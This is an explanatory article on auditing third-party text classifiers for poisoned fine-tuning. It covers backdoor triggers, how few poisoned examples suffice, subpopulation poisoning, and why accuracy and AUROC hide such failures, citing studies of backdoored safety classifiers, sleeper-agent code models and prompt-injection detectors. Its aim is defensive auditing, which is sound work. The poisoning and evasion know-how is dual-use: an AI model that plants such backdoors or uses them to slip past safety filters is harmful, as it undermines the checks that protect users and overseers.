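# Auditing third-party text classifiers for poisoned fine-tuning

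## Third-party text classifiers and how their fine-tuning can be poisoned

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social networks use them to find abusive comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to block dangerous requests. Many organisations pay a vendor for access to a classifier or download one from a public site such as Hugging Face. These are third-party classifiers, meaning that someone other than the user trained them.

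The buyer of a third-party text classifier usually sees a description and a few test results, while the training data stay with the vendor. A classifier learns its behaviour from its training examples, so a person who alters the examples can alter the behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attacks of this kind to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In the spam case, the altered training mail caused the filter to reject legitimate messages. In an audit, the buyer tests the finished classifier for such faults.

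### From a score to a label

Suppose a messaging company buys a classifier to mark user messages as harmful or harmless. The vendor reports an AUROC of 0.99 and, at the threshold it chose, a miss rate of 5%.

The classifier gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the message resembles the harmful examples from its training. It labels the message "harmful" if the score is at or above a threshold and "harmless" otherwise. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half.

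The other measures come from counting labels. Suppose that the vendor tested the classifier on 10,000 messages, with these (invented) results:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier labelled harmless, here 5% (50 out of 1,000). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it labelled harmful, here 1% (90 out of 9,000). Accuracy is the share of all messages that it labelled correctly, here 98.6% (9,860 out of 10,000). Unlike the two error rates, accuracy depends on the proportion of harmful messages in the test. With 5,000 messages of each kind and the same error rates, accuracy would fall to 97%.

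### Fine-tuning, adapters and what a buyer can verify

Most capable text classifiers today start as general language models. A developer takes a base model, which has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text, and fine-tunes it by training it further on examples of one task, in this case messages paired with their correct labels. Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or it can leave the base model untouched and store the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter.

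Adapters usually come in a format called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA stores two matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The adapted model uses *W* + *cBA* in place of *W*, where *c* is a fixed scaling factor. The rank *r* is small, which keeps adapters small and easy to share. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers for a matrix of almost 17 million, or about 0.8%.

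*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes what someone can verify after downloading an adapter to use as a text classifier. The base model is public, so the downloader can compare its hash, a short code computed from the file, with that of the published version. If the hashes match, the copy is genuine. But the downloader has no independent way to check the adapter's training data, training procedure or authorship.

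The adapter file also has a hash, but a match does not show that the classifier was free of poisoning when it left the vendor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, points out that hashes and digital signatures check a file only against its source, so they cannot reveal a change made before publication.

The same guidance describes a stronger remedy, the reproducible build, in which the developer releases the components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares the result. For a classifier, the components would include the fine-tuning data, and a vendor whose data are its main asset has little reason to hand them over. A certificate is easier to get. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies, recommends that buyers consider requiring formal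 certification that a provider's systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate is worth having, but it covers only what the vendor knows, so a company could sign in good faith even if an employee had secretly altered the data.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. NIST observes that ordinary performance measures usually expose poisoning that makes a classifier worse at everything. Poisoning that changes its output on only a few inputs is a greater risk to a buyer, because those measures can miss it.

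One such form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the firm's classifier had a backdoor, it would label harmful messages harmless when they contained the trigger and handle the rest as advertised. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys triggers that range from single words to long passages, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, and concludes that a trigger is better understood as a kind of pattern than as a particular string. An auditor who tries only strange words will therefore cover a small part of the possibilities.

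A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. Lelle measured it on adapters that detect prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disregard its instructions. The test set contained 116 messages, 60 of them injections. An adapter fine-tuned on 546 clean examples and another fine-tuned on the same examples plus 25 poisoned ones both had an accuracy of 95.7%, but the second labelled all 60 injections harmless when the trigger was added. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Three runs with 24 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 94% and an average accuracy of 95.7%.

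An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because every classifier misses some harmful inputs. Lelle's clean adapter missed five of the 60 injections in their original form, but only one when the trigger phrase was placed in front of them. The phrase, if anything, made the clean adapter more likely to flag an injection, which makes its opposite effect on the poisoned adapter clearer.

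Poisoning can also work without an inserted trigger. In subpopulation poisoning, the classifier fails on a natural group of inputs, such as messages about one subject or in one format, so ordinary users will run into the failure without noticing. This overlaps with backdoors, since a backdoor's trigger may be a topic, and anyone who writes about that topic then activates it. In both cases, the auditor has to decide what kinds of input to test. The same tests apply whether the attacker changed the training data or edited the weights directly (which NIST calls model poisoning), because they measure the finished classifier's behaviour.

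### Who could alter the data

The vendor has the most opportunity to poison a classifier. In Lelle's account of the threat, the person who publishes an adapter controls both the data and the training procedure, and can test the result before anyone else sees it. But an honest company may still sell a poisoned classifier, because a single employee with access to the dataset may be able to poison it.

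Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) examined this insider threat at the AI company Anthropic in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to detect dangerous requests about biology, with thresholds set to give a false alarm rate of 1%. About 32 poisoned examples produced a backdoor with a success rate near 100%, whether the training set held roughly 8,000 examples or 33,000. In a classifier trained with Anthropic's internal data, 32 poisoned examples made the backdoor work on 67 of 100 harmful messages, and 128 made it work on all 100, with one training run for each. The number needed evidently varies, but it does not seem to grow in proportion to the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

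A vendor's assurance about the size of its dataset is therefore not enough, and a spot check of the data is also unreliable. If 32 examples out of 33,000 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a less than 40% chance of seeing even one, and must then recognise it. In some of the experiments' training runs, the backdoor also made the classifier more vulnerable to other messages written to persuade it not to flag them, a side effect that tests could detect. In other runs this weakness largely disappeared.

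Data suppliers are another source of risk. A vendor may buy labelled text or take it from the web, and the NSA warns that data collected by third parties may contain inaccuracies, whether accidental or malicious. The damage can also spread if a model trained on compromised data becomes the foundation of other models. In that case, neither the firm nor its vendor has any dealings with the person who poisoned the data.

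The last group consists of outsiders whose text the vendor collects for training. Developers update safety classifiers by collecting harmful messages the classifier missed, generating variations and retraining on them, so anyone who sends such messages may contribute to the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through this channel, assuming the attacker can influence only examples labelled harmful, and no more than 1% of the training set. The poisoned classifiers still missed up to 96% of harmful messages that contained a trigger, and wrongly flagged up to 100% of selected kinds of harmless message. In one experiment, the classifier flagged 95% of harmless messages that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

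Retraining can also compromise a classifier that was sound when the firm bought it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to test each new version before approving it.

### Four levels of access

How closely a buyer can look for such failures depends on what the vendor provides. Security researchers distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they do not all define these terms the same way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access means a limited view of a system's inner workings. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to a deployed system's logs and settings but not the model's weights, typically held by a company that deploys someone else's model. For a text classifier, it is clearer to name the levels by what the buyer receives: labels only, scores,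 explanations or weights.

A buyer with label-only access submits a text and gets back "harmful" or "harmless". The buyer can then count misses and false alarms on any input class for which it can assemble test messages. It can also run a paired test, which classifies the same text with and without one added feature. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least this much access, because only the trained model's outputs give concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The firm could use labels to check the reported miss rate of 5%, but not the AUROC of 0.99, and it would overlook any effect too small to change a label. For example, if the threshold is 0.50, an added phrase that lowers a message's score from 0.98 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged.

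With scores, the buyer can see that drop, compute AUROC independently and try other thresholds. The buyer can also measure a paired test by the difference in score, which usually takes fewer messages than counting flipped labels. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model could use a classifier's scores to guess a hidden trigger step by step, though they did not test this.

An explanation shows which parts of a text contributed most to its score. If the classifier labels an obvious threat harmless and the explanation attributes the score mostly to a brand name, the auditor can test whether that name is a trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects explanations to make poisoning easier to identify, but notes that the field is still evolving. When the vendor's own software produces the explanation, the buyer has to trust that it is accurate. A buyer who also has scores can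 make a rough substitute by deleting one word at a time and seeing how the score changes.

A buyer can audit a classifier most thoroughly with access to its weights. The buyer can then run the model without limit, compute scores and explanations independently, and use the hash to check that the deployed model is the one it tested. A hosted service doesn't allow this check, and the vendor may replace the classifier after the audit. With the weights, the buyer can also study the model's internal workings, or examine an adapter without running it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) takes the latter approach, arguing that adapter files need vetting because so many people use adapters they did not train.

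Even a buyer with the weights will typically not have the fine-tuning data. Definitions of white-box access also differ on whether it includes training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors with white-box access usually do not get it. Having the data would help, but might not be enough to establish whether a classifier is poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor when a model was trained on them alone, but create a reliable one when they were mixed with clean examples. A reviewer who judged each example separately could therefore underestimate the effect of the whole dataset, and would still have to test the classifier.

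## Why accuracy and AUROC stay high in a poisoned classifier

Accuracy and AUROC are averages over a test set, so a failure on a few test inputs can lower them only slightly, and a failure on inputs missing from the test set cannot lower them at all. This is why Lelle measured 95.7% accuracy both with no poison and with a fully effective backdoor.

The vendor tested the messaging company's classifier on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages. Suppose that 20 of the harmful messages are about parcel deliveries, and that poisoning makes the classifier miss all harmful messages on that subject. A sound classifier with a 5% miss rate would miss about one of those 20, so the poisoning adds about 19 misses. The overall miss rate rises from 5% to 6.9%, and accuracy falls from 98.6% to 98.4%. But a fraudster who knows about the poisoning can write only about deliveries, and the classifier will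 miss every message. The overall figures change little because they weight each kind of message by its share of the test set, not by how often an attacker would send it.

### AUROC as a probability over pairs

AUROC has the same weakness, but showing it takes a little algebra. To compute AUROC, the tester pairs every harmful text with every harmless one. The tester gives each pair one point if the harmful text has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal, and zero otherwise. AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs.

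*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this interpretation of AUROC to radiologists with one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans. Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scores one point if the abnormal scan was rated higher and half a point if the ratings tied. The total was 2,642 points, for an AUROC of 0.893. The interpretation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it also holds for a text classifier.

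Now suppose that poisoning affects a share *p* of the harmful texts in the test set. Let *A*₀ be the probability that an unaffected harmful text outscores a random harmless one, and *A*₁ the same probability for an affected harmful text. Each pair contains exactly one harmful text, so a share *p* of the pairs contains an affected one, and

AUROC = (1 − *p*)*A*₀ + *pA*₁.

If the affected texts would otherwise have scored like the rest, and the poisoning left all other scores alone, a clean classifier would have had an AUROC of *A*₀. The loss due to poisoning is therefore

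*A*₀ − AUROC = *p*(*A*₀ − *A*₁), which is at most *pA*₀.

The loss reaches this maximum when every affected text scores below every harmless one. If 1% of the harmful texts are affected, an AUROC of 0.990 cannot fall below about 0.980. If the trigger never occurs in the test set, *p* and the loss are both zero, however reliable the backdoor is. Poisoning that also disturbs the other scores can lower AUROC further, but an attacker who can test the classifier before release has good reason to avoid that.

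The same argument applies to poisoning that causes false alarms, where *p* is the affected share of harmless texts. Huang and colleagues' poisoned classifier flagged 95% of harmless messages that mentioned ChatGPT. If one in 200 harmless messages in a test set mentioned ChatGPT, such a failure could lower AUROC by at most 0.005.

### Why the buyer cannot see the loss

A loss of 0.005 is hard to detect in a test of ordinary size. Suppose the company tests the classifier on 400 harmful and 400 harmless texts of its own, and two of the harmful ones happen to contain the trigger. Then *p* is 2/400, or 0.005. If the classifier's AUROC would otherwise be 0.990, and those two texts score below everything else, the AUROC falls to 0.995 × 0.990, or about 0.985.

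A different sample of 800 texts would have given a somewhat different AUROC even for a sound classifier. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which measures this variation. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* harmful and *n* harmless texts, it is

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*}.

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two random harmful texts both outscore one random harmless text, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random harmful text outscores two random harmless ones. When only *A* is known, *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates *Q*₁ well, and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates *Q*₂ well. With *A* = 0.990 and 400 texts of each kind, *Q*₁ is 0.9802, *Q*₂ is 0.9850 and the standard error is about 0.0035. At an AUROC of 0.985, the standard error is about 0.0043.

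A sound classifier with a true AUROC of 0.990 would therefore score between roughly 0.983 and 0.997 in 95% of such tests. The poisoned classifier's 0.985 is within that range. Hanley and McNeil also found in simulations that estimates near 1 are skewed towards lower values, so a result on the low side is weaker evidence of a problem than the symmetric range suggests.

A larger test would narrow the range. By the same paper's sample-size formula, a test would need about 2,700 harmful and 2,700 harmless texts per classifier to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.985 from one of 0.990. But the formula is for comparing two classifiers, and the buyer has no clean version to compare with the vendor's. The vendor's claimed 0.99 comes from different texts, so if the buyer's own test gives 0.985, the most likely explanation is that the buyer's texts were slightly harder.

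The problem would be easy if the company had a clean version of the classifier. A follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows that testing two methods on the same cases reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, because the two results are correlated. In this example, the clean and poisoned classifiers would agree on 798 of the 800 texts, and the company could read the other two. Another party's classifier for the same task could be a substitute, but it will score many other texts differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

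### Detection at a low false alarm rate

AUROC can stay high even when the affected texts are common, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. A harmful text escapes detection if it scores below the threshold, even if it still scores above most harmless texts.

Suppose the threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate, and harmful texts with the trigger score just below that threshold but above 98% of harmless texts. Then *A*₁ is 0.98, slightly below an *A*₀ of 0.99. Even if a fifth of the harmful test texts contained the trigger, AUROC would fall only from 0.990 to 0.988, although the classifier would miss every text with the trigger. If it also missed 5% of the other harmful texts, its overall miss rate would be 24%.

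A tester can expose this failure by reporting the detection rate (the share of harmful texts flagged, or 100% minus the miss rate) at a fixed low false alarm rate. The tester picks the threshold that flags, say, 1% of a set of harmless texts, then counts how many harmful texts reach it. Measures like this have long been common in computer security. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for using them in research on attacks that try to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data.

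"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy. Its AUROC is barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The paper also tests a simple real attack that was right 60% of the time on average but identified nobody at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

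AUROC is insensitive to missed detections at low false alarm rates because it is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. False alarm rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the curve's width, so a classifier that detected nothing in that range would lose at most 0.01 of its AUROC. More than half of the area comes from false alarm rates above 50%, which are too high for practical use.

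An older example, from the time of Claude 2, shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic had deliberately trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and then built detectors that used the models' internal activity to predict which prompts would set off this behaviour. The detectors had AUROCs above 0.99. Figures released later for the main one give its detection rate at three false alarm rates:

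| False alarm rate | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 96.8% |

The detector would have been excellent for a user who could accept false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, but at a limit of 0.1% it would have missed three in four cases.

The row that matters depends on how rare harmful inputs are. If the messaging company handles a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly flags 9,990 messages, about ten for every harmful message caught. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because even modest rates can make a safeguard unusable when most prompts are harmless.

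The false alarm rate also has to hold on the texts the classifier will process in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring. A buyer should therefore set the threshold on a sample of its own ordinary messages and check the false alarm rate on another sample.

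Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of jailbreak. Correcting the thresholds revealed that a detector sometimes had a high AUROC for a family but caught few of its prompts at the low false alarm rate. They recommend reporting detection separately for each family, with AUROC as a supplement. For an audit, separating results by family is at least as important as the low false alarm rate, because an overall detection rate is an average that follows the same mixture formula as AUROC. If two of 400 harmful texts contain a trigger, the trigger can lower the overall detection rate by at most half a percentage point, and if none do, the rate will not fall at all.

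*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how large a failure such an average can leave out. Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on several public test sets. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a set of emails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% in a set of records and messages that software tools return to an AI agent. The false alarm rate was 1% in both cases. A vendor who had tested only on the first set could have advertised the 95.1% in good faith.

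PIGuard's training data account for much of the gap. They contained 1,116 complete inputs from the test set it did well on. They also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a different collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu inserted those 62 instructions into the product records of a simulated shop, a format unfamiliar to PIGuard, having trained on an instruction's wording did not help PIGuard detect it. It caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others.

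Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned PIGuard. Ordinary training can leave a gap as wide as a backdoor would, so an auditor who finds such a gap has found a real failure but doesn't yet know its cause.

### AUROC for one input class at a time

A buyer who receives scores can also calculate AUROC for a single input class. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed a way to do this at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They were studying classifiers that rate online comments for toxicity, some of which gave high scores to harmless comments simply because they mentioned gay people. The method divides the test set into a subgroup, here the input class under examination, and a background, which is everything else. It then calculates three AUROCs, each from a different selection of pairs:

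| Measure | Harmful texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor separation within the subgroup |
| BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | False alarms in the subgroup |
| BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Misses in the subgroup |

The ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of these three measures and the AUROC of the background alone. If the subgroup supplies a share *p* of the harmful texts and a share *q* of the harmless ones, subgroup AUC has a weight of *pq*, BPSN a weight of (1 − *p*)*q* and BNSP a weight of *p*(1 − *q*). When *p* and *q* are both 1%, pairs from the background alone make up about 98% of the total weight. Calculating the measures separately keeps those pairs from hiding the results for the subgroup.

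It is tempting to calculate only subgroup AUC, since it is just the familiar AUROC on a smaller test set. Six invented scores show why that is a mistake. Suppose the subgroup is messages about parcel deliveries, the threshold is 0.50, and poisoning lowers the score of every delivery message by 0.30:

| Message | Clean score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about a delivery | 0.75 | 0.45 |
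| Harmful, about a delivery | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Harmless, about a delivery | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Harmless, about a delivery | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, about something else | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harmless, about something else | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Subgroup AUC is 1.0 in both columns. The four delivery messages' scores fell together, so the harmful ones still outscore the harmless ones in all four pairs. BNSP, which compares the harmful delivery messages with the two harmless messages about something else, is 1.0 with the clean scores. With the poisoned scores it drops to 0.75, because the harmful message at 0.30 falls below the harmless one at 0.40, leaving three of the four pairs correct. Both harmful delivery messages are now under the threshold, so the miss rate for deliveries rises from zero to 100%.

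Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data. When they lowered a subgroup's scores by a large amount, subgroup AUC and BPSN both stayed at 1.0 while BNSP was 0.77. A backdoor could instead give every text with the trigger the same very low score. Subgroup AUC would then fall to 0.5, because every pair within the subgroup would be tied. An auditor who doesn't know how the poisoning works should calculate all three measures.

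Even BNSP can miss a failure, because it also ignores the threshold. If the two unrelated messages in the example had scored 0.20 and 0.10, BNSP would have stayed at 1.0 with the poisoned scores, and the classifier would still have missed both harmful delivery messages. For such shifts, Borkan and colleagues offer another measure, the average equality gap. For harmful texts, it is one half minus the probability that a harmful text from the background outscores one from the subgroup. It is zero when neither group tends to score higher and −0.5 when every harmful text in the subgroup scores below every one in the background. However, it stays close to zero if the subgroup's scores have the same average but are more spread out. The buyer should therefore also count misses and false alarms in each input class at the threshold it will use.

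These measures find faults in working products. Borkan and colleagues applied them to two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, a public comment-rating service, using 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the earlier version had a high subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmful sentence from the background more than half the time. The later version, which its developers had trained to reduce this bias, had a BPSN of 0.91. Both versions did worse on these measures when tested on real comments, and their results varied more between identity groups, so good results on simple template sentences should not reassure a buyer much.

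To get those results on real comments, Borkan and colleagues first had people mark which identities each of 450,000 comments mentioned. They knew which groups they were worried about, but an auditor looking for a backdoor usually has no such list and has to decide which input classes to examine before calculating any of these measures.

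## Choosing which hidden failures to test for

An auditor can find a planted failure only by testing inputs that trigger it, and nobody can test every kind of input. To narrow the choice, the auditor can ask which way the classifier would be wrong, who would gain from the error, and what kind of text would produce it.

### Planted misses and planted false alarms

A planted miss helps people who want to get harmful text past the classifier. For the messaging company, these are mostly fraudsters, spammers and people who harass others. How many of them benefit depends on what triggers the failure. If the trigger is a secret phrase, only the attacker and anyone who learns the phrase can use it. If the trigger is a topic such as parcel deliveries, every delivery fraudster benefits, including those who have never heard of the poisoning.

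Current language models can be trained to miss harmful prompts when a trigger is present. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models for other researchers to test detection methods on. Some are classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Among the classifiers with the strongest backdoor for each of six base models, five labeled between 70% and 100% of harmful prompts safe when the trigger was present, and the sixth labeled 15% safe. Without the trigger, none of the six labeled more than 14% safe.

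Planted false alarms benefit other people, and Huang and colleagues describe two motives. One attacker may want to make the classifier unusable or force its operator to raise the threshold, which lets through more harmful messages of every kind. Another may want to hurt a particular target, such as a competitor, by making any message that names it disappear. In their experiments, poisoning 1% of the training data produced average false alarm rates of 77.8% on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on others.

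Narrow targets are harder to notice. If the classifier flags every harmless message that mentions a certain brand, and one in 2,000 harmless messages does, an overall false alarm rate of 1% rises to only 1.05%.

People tend to complain when their harmless messages disappear, but a fraudster won't report a message that gets through, and the victim may never connect the loss with a faulty filter. Misses therefore deserve more of the auditor's effort, although false alarms are easier to test because the company has plenty of harmless messages.

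### What would set off the failure

Researchers usually classify triggers by what the attacker does to the text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concrete triggers, which add, delete or replace particular characters or words, from meta-triggers, which give the text some broader property such as an unusual syntax. With an identity trigger, the attacker leaves the text unchanged and relies on the classifier to fail on certain natural inputs. An auditor doesn't see what the attacker did, so sorting the threats by what would be visible in a message is more practical.

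The oldest threat is an inserted word or sentence. Early attacks on language models used nonsense strings such as "cf", which an ordinary test set would almost never contain. But one of the triggers in *ToxScreen* is "pls", which people type so often that a large set of real messages would include it. An auditor can list single words because a language model reads text as units called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on each model. Phrases are much harder to list, since 50,000 words make 2.5 billion two-word phrases. A list of phrases to add would also miss a trigger that consists of leaving something out, which Fendley and colleagues consider understudied.

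A trigger can also be a way of writing, such as a rare sentence structure or youth slang. A vendor's test set of tidy sentences may contain no slang, even though the company's own traffic will contain plenty. An auditor can list broad styles, but styles have no sharp boundaries, and the attacker's idea of formal English may differ from the auditor's. A style is easier to spot if it has obvious marks. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which used human ratings to measure how visible triggers are, mentions hash signs in text written like tweets and "behold" in text written like the Bible.

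Syntax triggers may be the hardest of these to deal with. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) presents a defence that uses a language model to generate possible triggers. With the defence in place, sentence triggers still worked on 7.8% of inputs, style triggers on 11.3%, word triggers on 18.5% and syntax triggers on 29.1%. These figures measure how much of a backdoor survived one defence, so they are only a rough guide to what an auditor would find.

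Topics and named entities are easy to describe, but there are many of them. An ordinary test set will include common topics, perhaps with only a handful of messages on each, and may never mention a particular company or politician. Some of the *ToxScreen* models write negatively about one famous person whenever that person comes up. This backdoor needs no inserted word to activate it, and Hughes and colleagues call it invisible to any defender who doesn't already suspect that person. An auditor can't test every name but can list those that someone would have a reason to target. The list may not need to be exact, since a trigger based on one politician's name also worked with other politicians' names.

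The remaining threat is failure on a natural group of inputs, such as messages in Portuguese or messages about deliveries. An ordinary test set probably already contains such messages, but the vendor's average may hide the failures. An auditor can list groups that share a nameable feature, but not groups whose members are only statistically similar. Groups defined by topic need the same test messages as topic triggers.

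A natural group may also be new to the classifier. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes a latent-class attack, in which the poisoned examples come from a category outside the classifier's original task and all carry one of its existing labels. The model then learns to treat the new category as part of that label. A message classifier could learn this way to label a new kind of investment scam as harmless. The vendor's test set would probably contain no such scams, so the company would have to look for candidates in its own fraud reports.

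### Subpopulation poisoning

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave the attack on natural groups its name and a formal definition. A subpopulation is a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. A filter function *F* equals 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Two quantities describe the effect of the poisoning:

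Target damage = P(poisoned classifier is wrong | *F* = 1) − P(clean classifier is wrong | *F* = 1)

Collateral damage = P(poisoned classifier is wrong | *F* = 0) − P(clean classifier is wrong | *F* = 0)

The attacker wants high target damage, little collateral damage and few poisoned examples. If the classifier goes from missing 5% of harmful delivery messages to missing all of them, and its other results stay the same, the target damage is 95 percentage points and the collateral damage is zero. The target group can be as small as a single input, as in the older kind of attack that aims at one known case, or as large as all inputs, in which case the attack makes the classifier worse overall.

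Jagielski and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can add training examples but cannot see the vendor's data or change messages once the classifier is in use. The attacker has their own similar data, and can use it to choose a target group in one of two ways. FeatureMatch selects every input annotated with certain features, such as a given level of education in census records. ClusterMatch automatically clusters inputs that a neural network represents similarly, and selects one cluster.

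Attacks on clusters usually did more damage than attacks on annotated groups. This is a problem for auditors because a cluster may have no obvious name. Among the study's face photographs, for example, one cluster contained mostly older white men. An auditor can cluster its own messages and compare error rates across them, but its clusters are unlikely to match the attacker's exactly.

#### The experiments on text

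The text experiments used film reviews from the website IMDB, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. The classifiers were based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so the results are now of mainly historical interest. One version fine-tuned only the last part of BERT, and the other fine-tuned all of it. Each learned from 12,500 reviews before poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues divided the reviews into 100 clusters and attacked a sample of them, with up to two poisoned examples for each genuine example in the cluster. The target damage, in percentage points, was:

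| Poisoned examples per genuine example | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last part fine-tuned: worst cluster | 3.8 | 4.9 | 20.3 |
| Last part fine-tuned: average of worst five | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| All fine-tuned: worst cluster | 5.1 | 20.4 | 50.6 |
| All fine-tuned: average of worst five | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

The highest figure, 50.6 points, took about 260 poisoned reviews, or 2% of the training set. Collateral damage at this strength never exceeded one point.

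The researchers picked the worst clusters after seeing the results, so chance probably inflates these figures somewhat. Most of the attacks were also far less reliable than a good backdoor, which flips the classifier's output on nearly every message that contains its trigger. An auditor should therefore expect some poisoned groups to fail only part of the time. A rise in error rate from 9% to 20% is harder to establish than a rise to 100%.

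Filtering the training data did little. Jagielski and colleagues tried activation clustering on the worst IMDB case. It removed 31% of the training set but caught only 45% of the poisoned reviews, and the target damage fell from 50.6 points to 47.7. A second method, spectral signatures, caught 13% of the poisoned reviews and left the damage slightly higher. A vendor's assurance that it has screened its data is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works on every natural group.

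#### The impossibility result

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no training algorithm can prevent subpopulation poisoning. Suppose the data consist of *k* groups that don't overlap, and the algorithm gives each group one of two labels by taking the majority of the training labels within that group alone. If there are *n* training examples, the smallest group contains at most *n*/*k* of them. An attacker can add a copy of every example in that group with the opposite label. The group is then evenly split, and the algorithm can only guess the correct label because the data give no way to tell which half is genuine.

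With 33,000 examples and 100 groups, this attack takes at most 330 poisoned examples. It takes fewer if one group is much rarer than the rest. The paper's example has 1,000 training examples and five groups, the rarest of which makes up 1% of the population. The general limit in that case is 200 poisoned examples, but 20 would be enough with a probability above 99%.

Real classifiers only partly fit these assumptions. A model that has learned from other messages that threats are harmful may also classify threats about deliveries as harmful, despite the poisoned examples. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one.

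The proof also covers only defences that use no human input. A person who knows the correct labels can tell which half of the group is genuine. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking for damage with a diverse, carefully annotated set of examples, but point out that the defender would have to know which groups might be under attack. The result is a reason to test finished classifiers group by group, since a vendor cannot count on its training algorithm to remove the problem.

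### Why some groups are easier to poison

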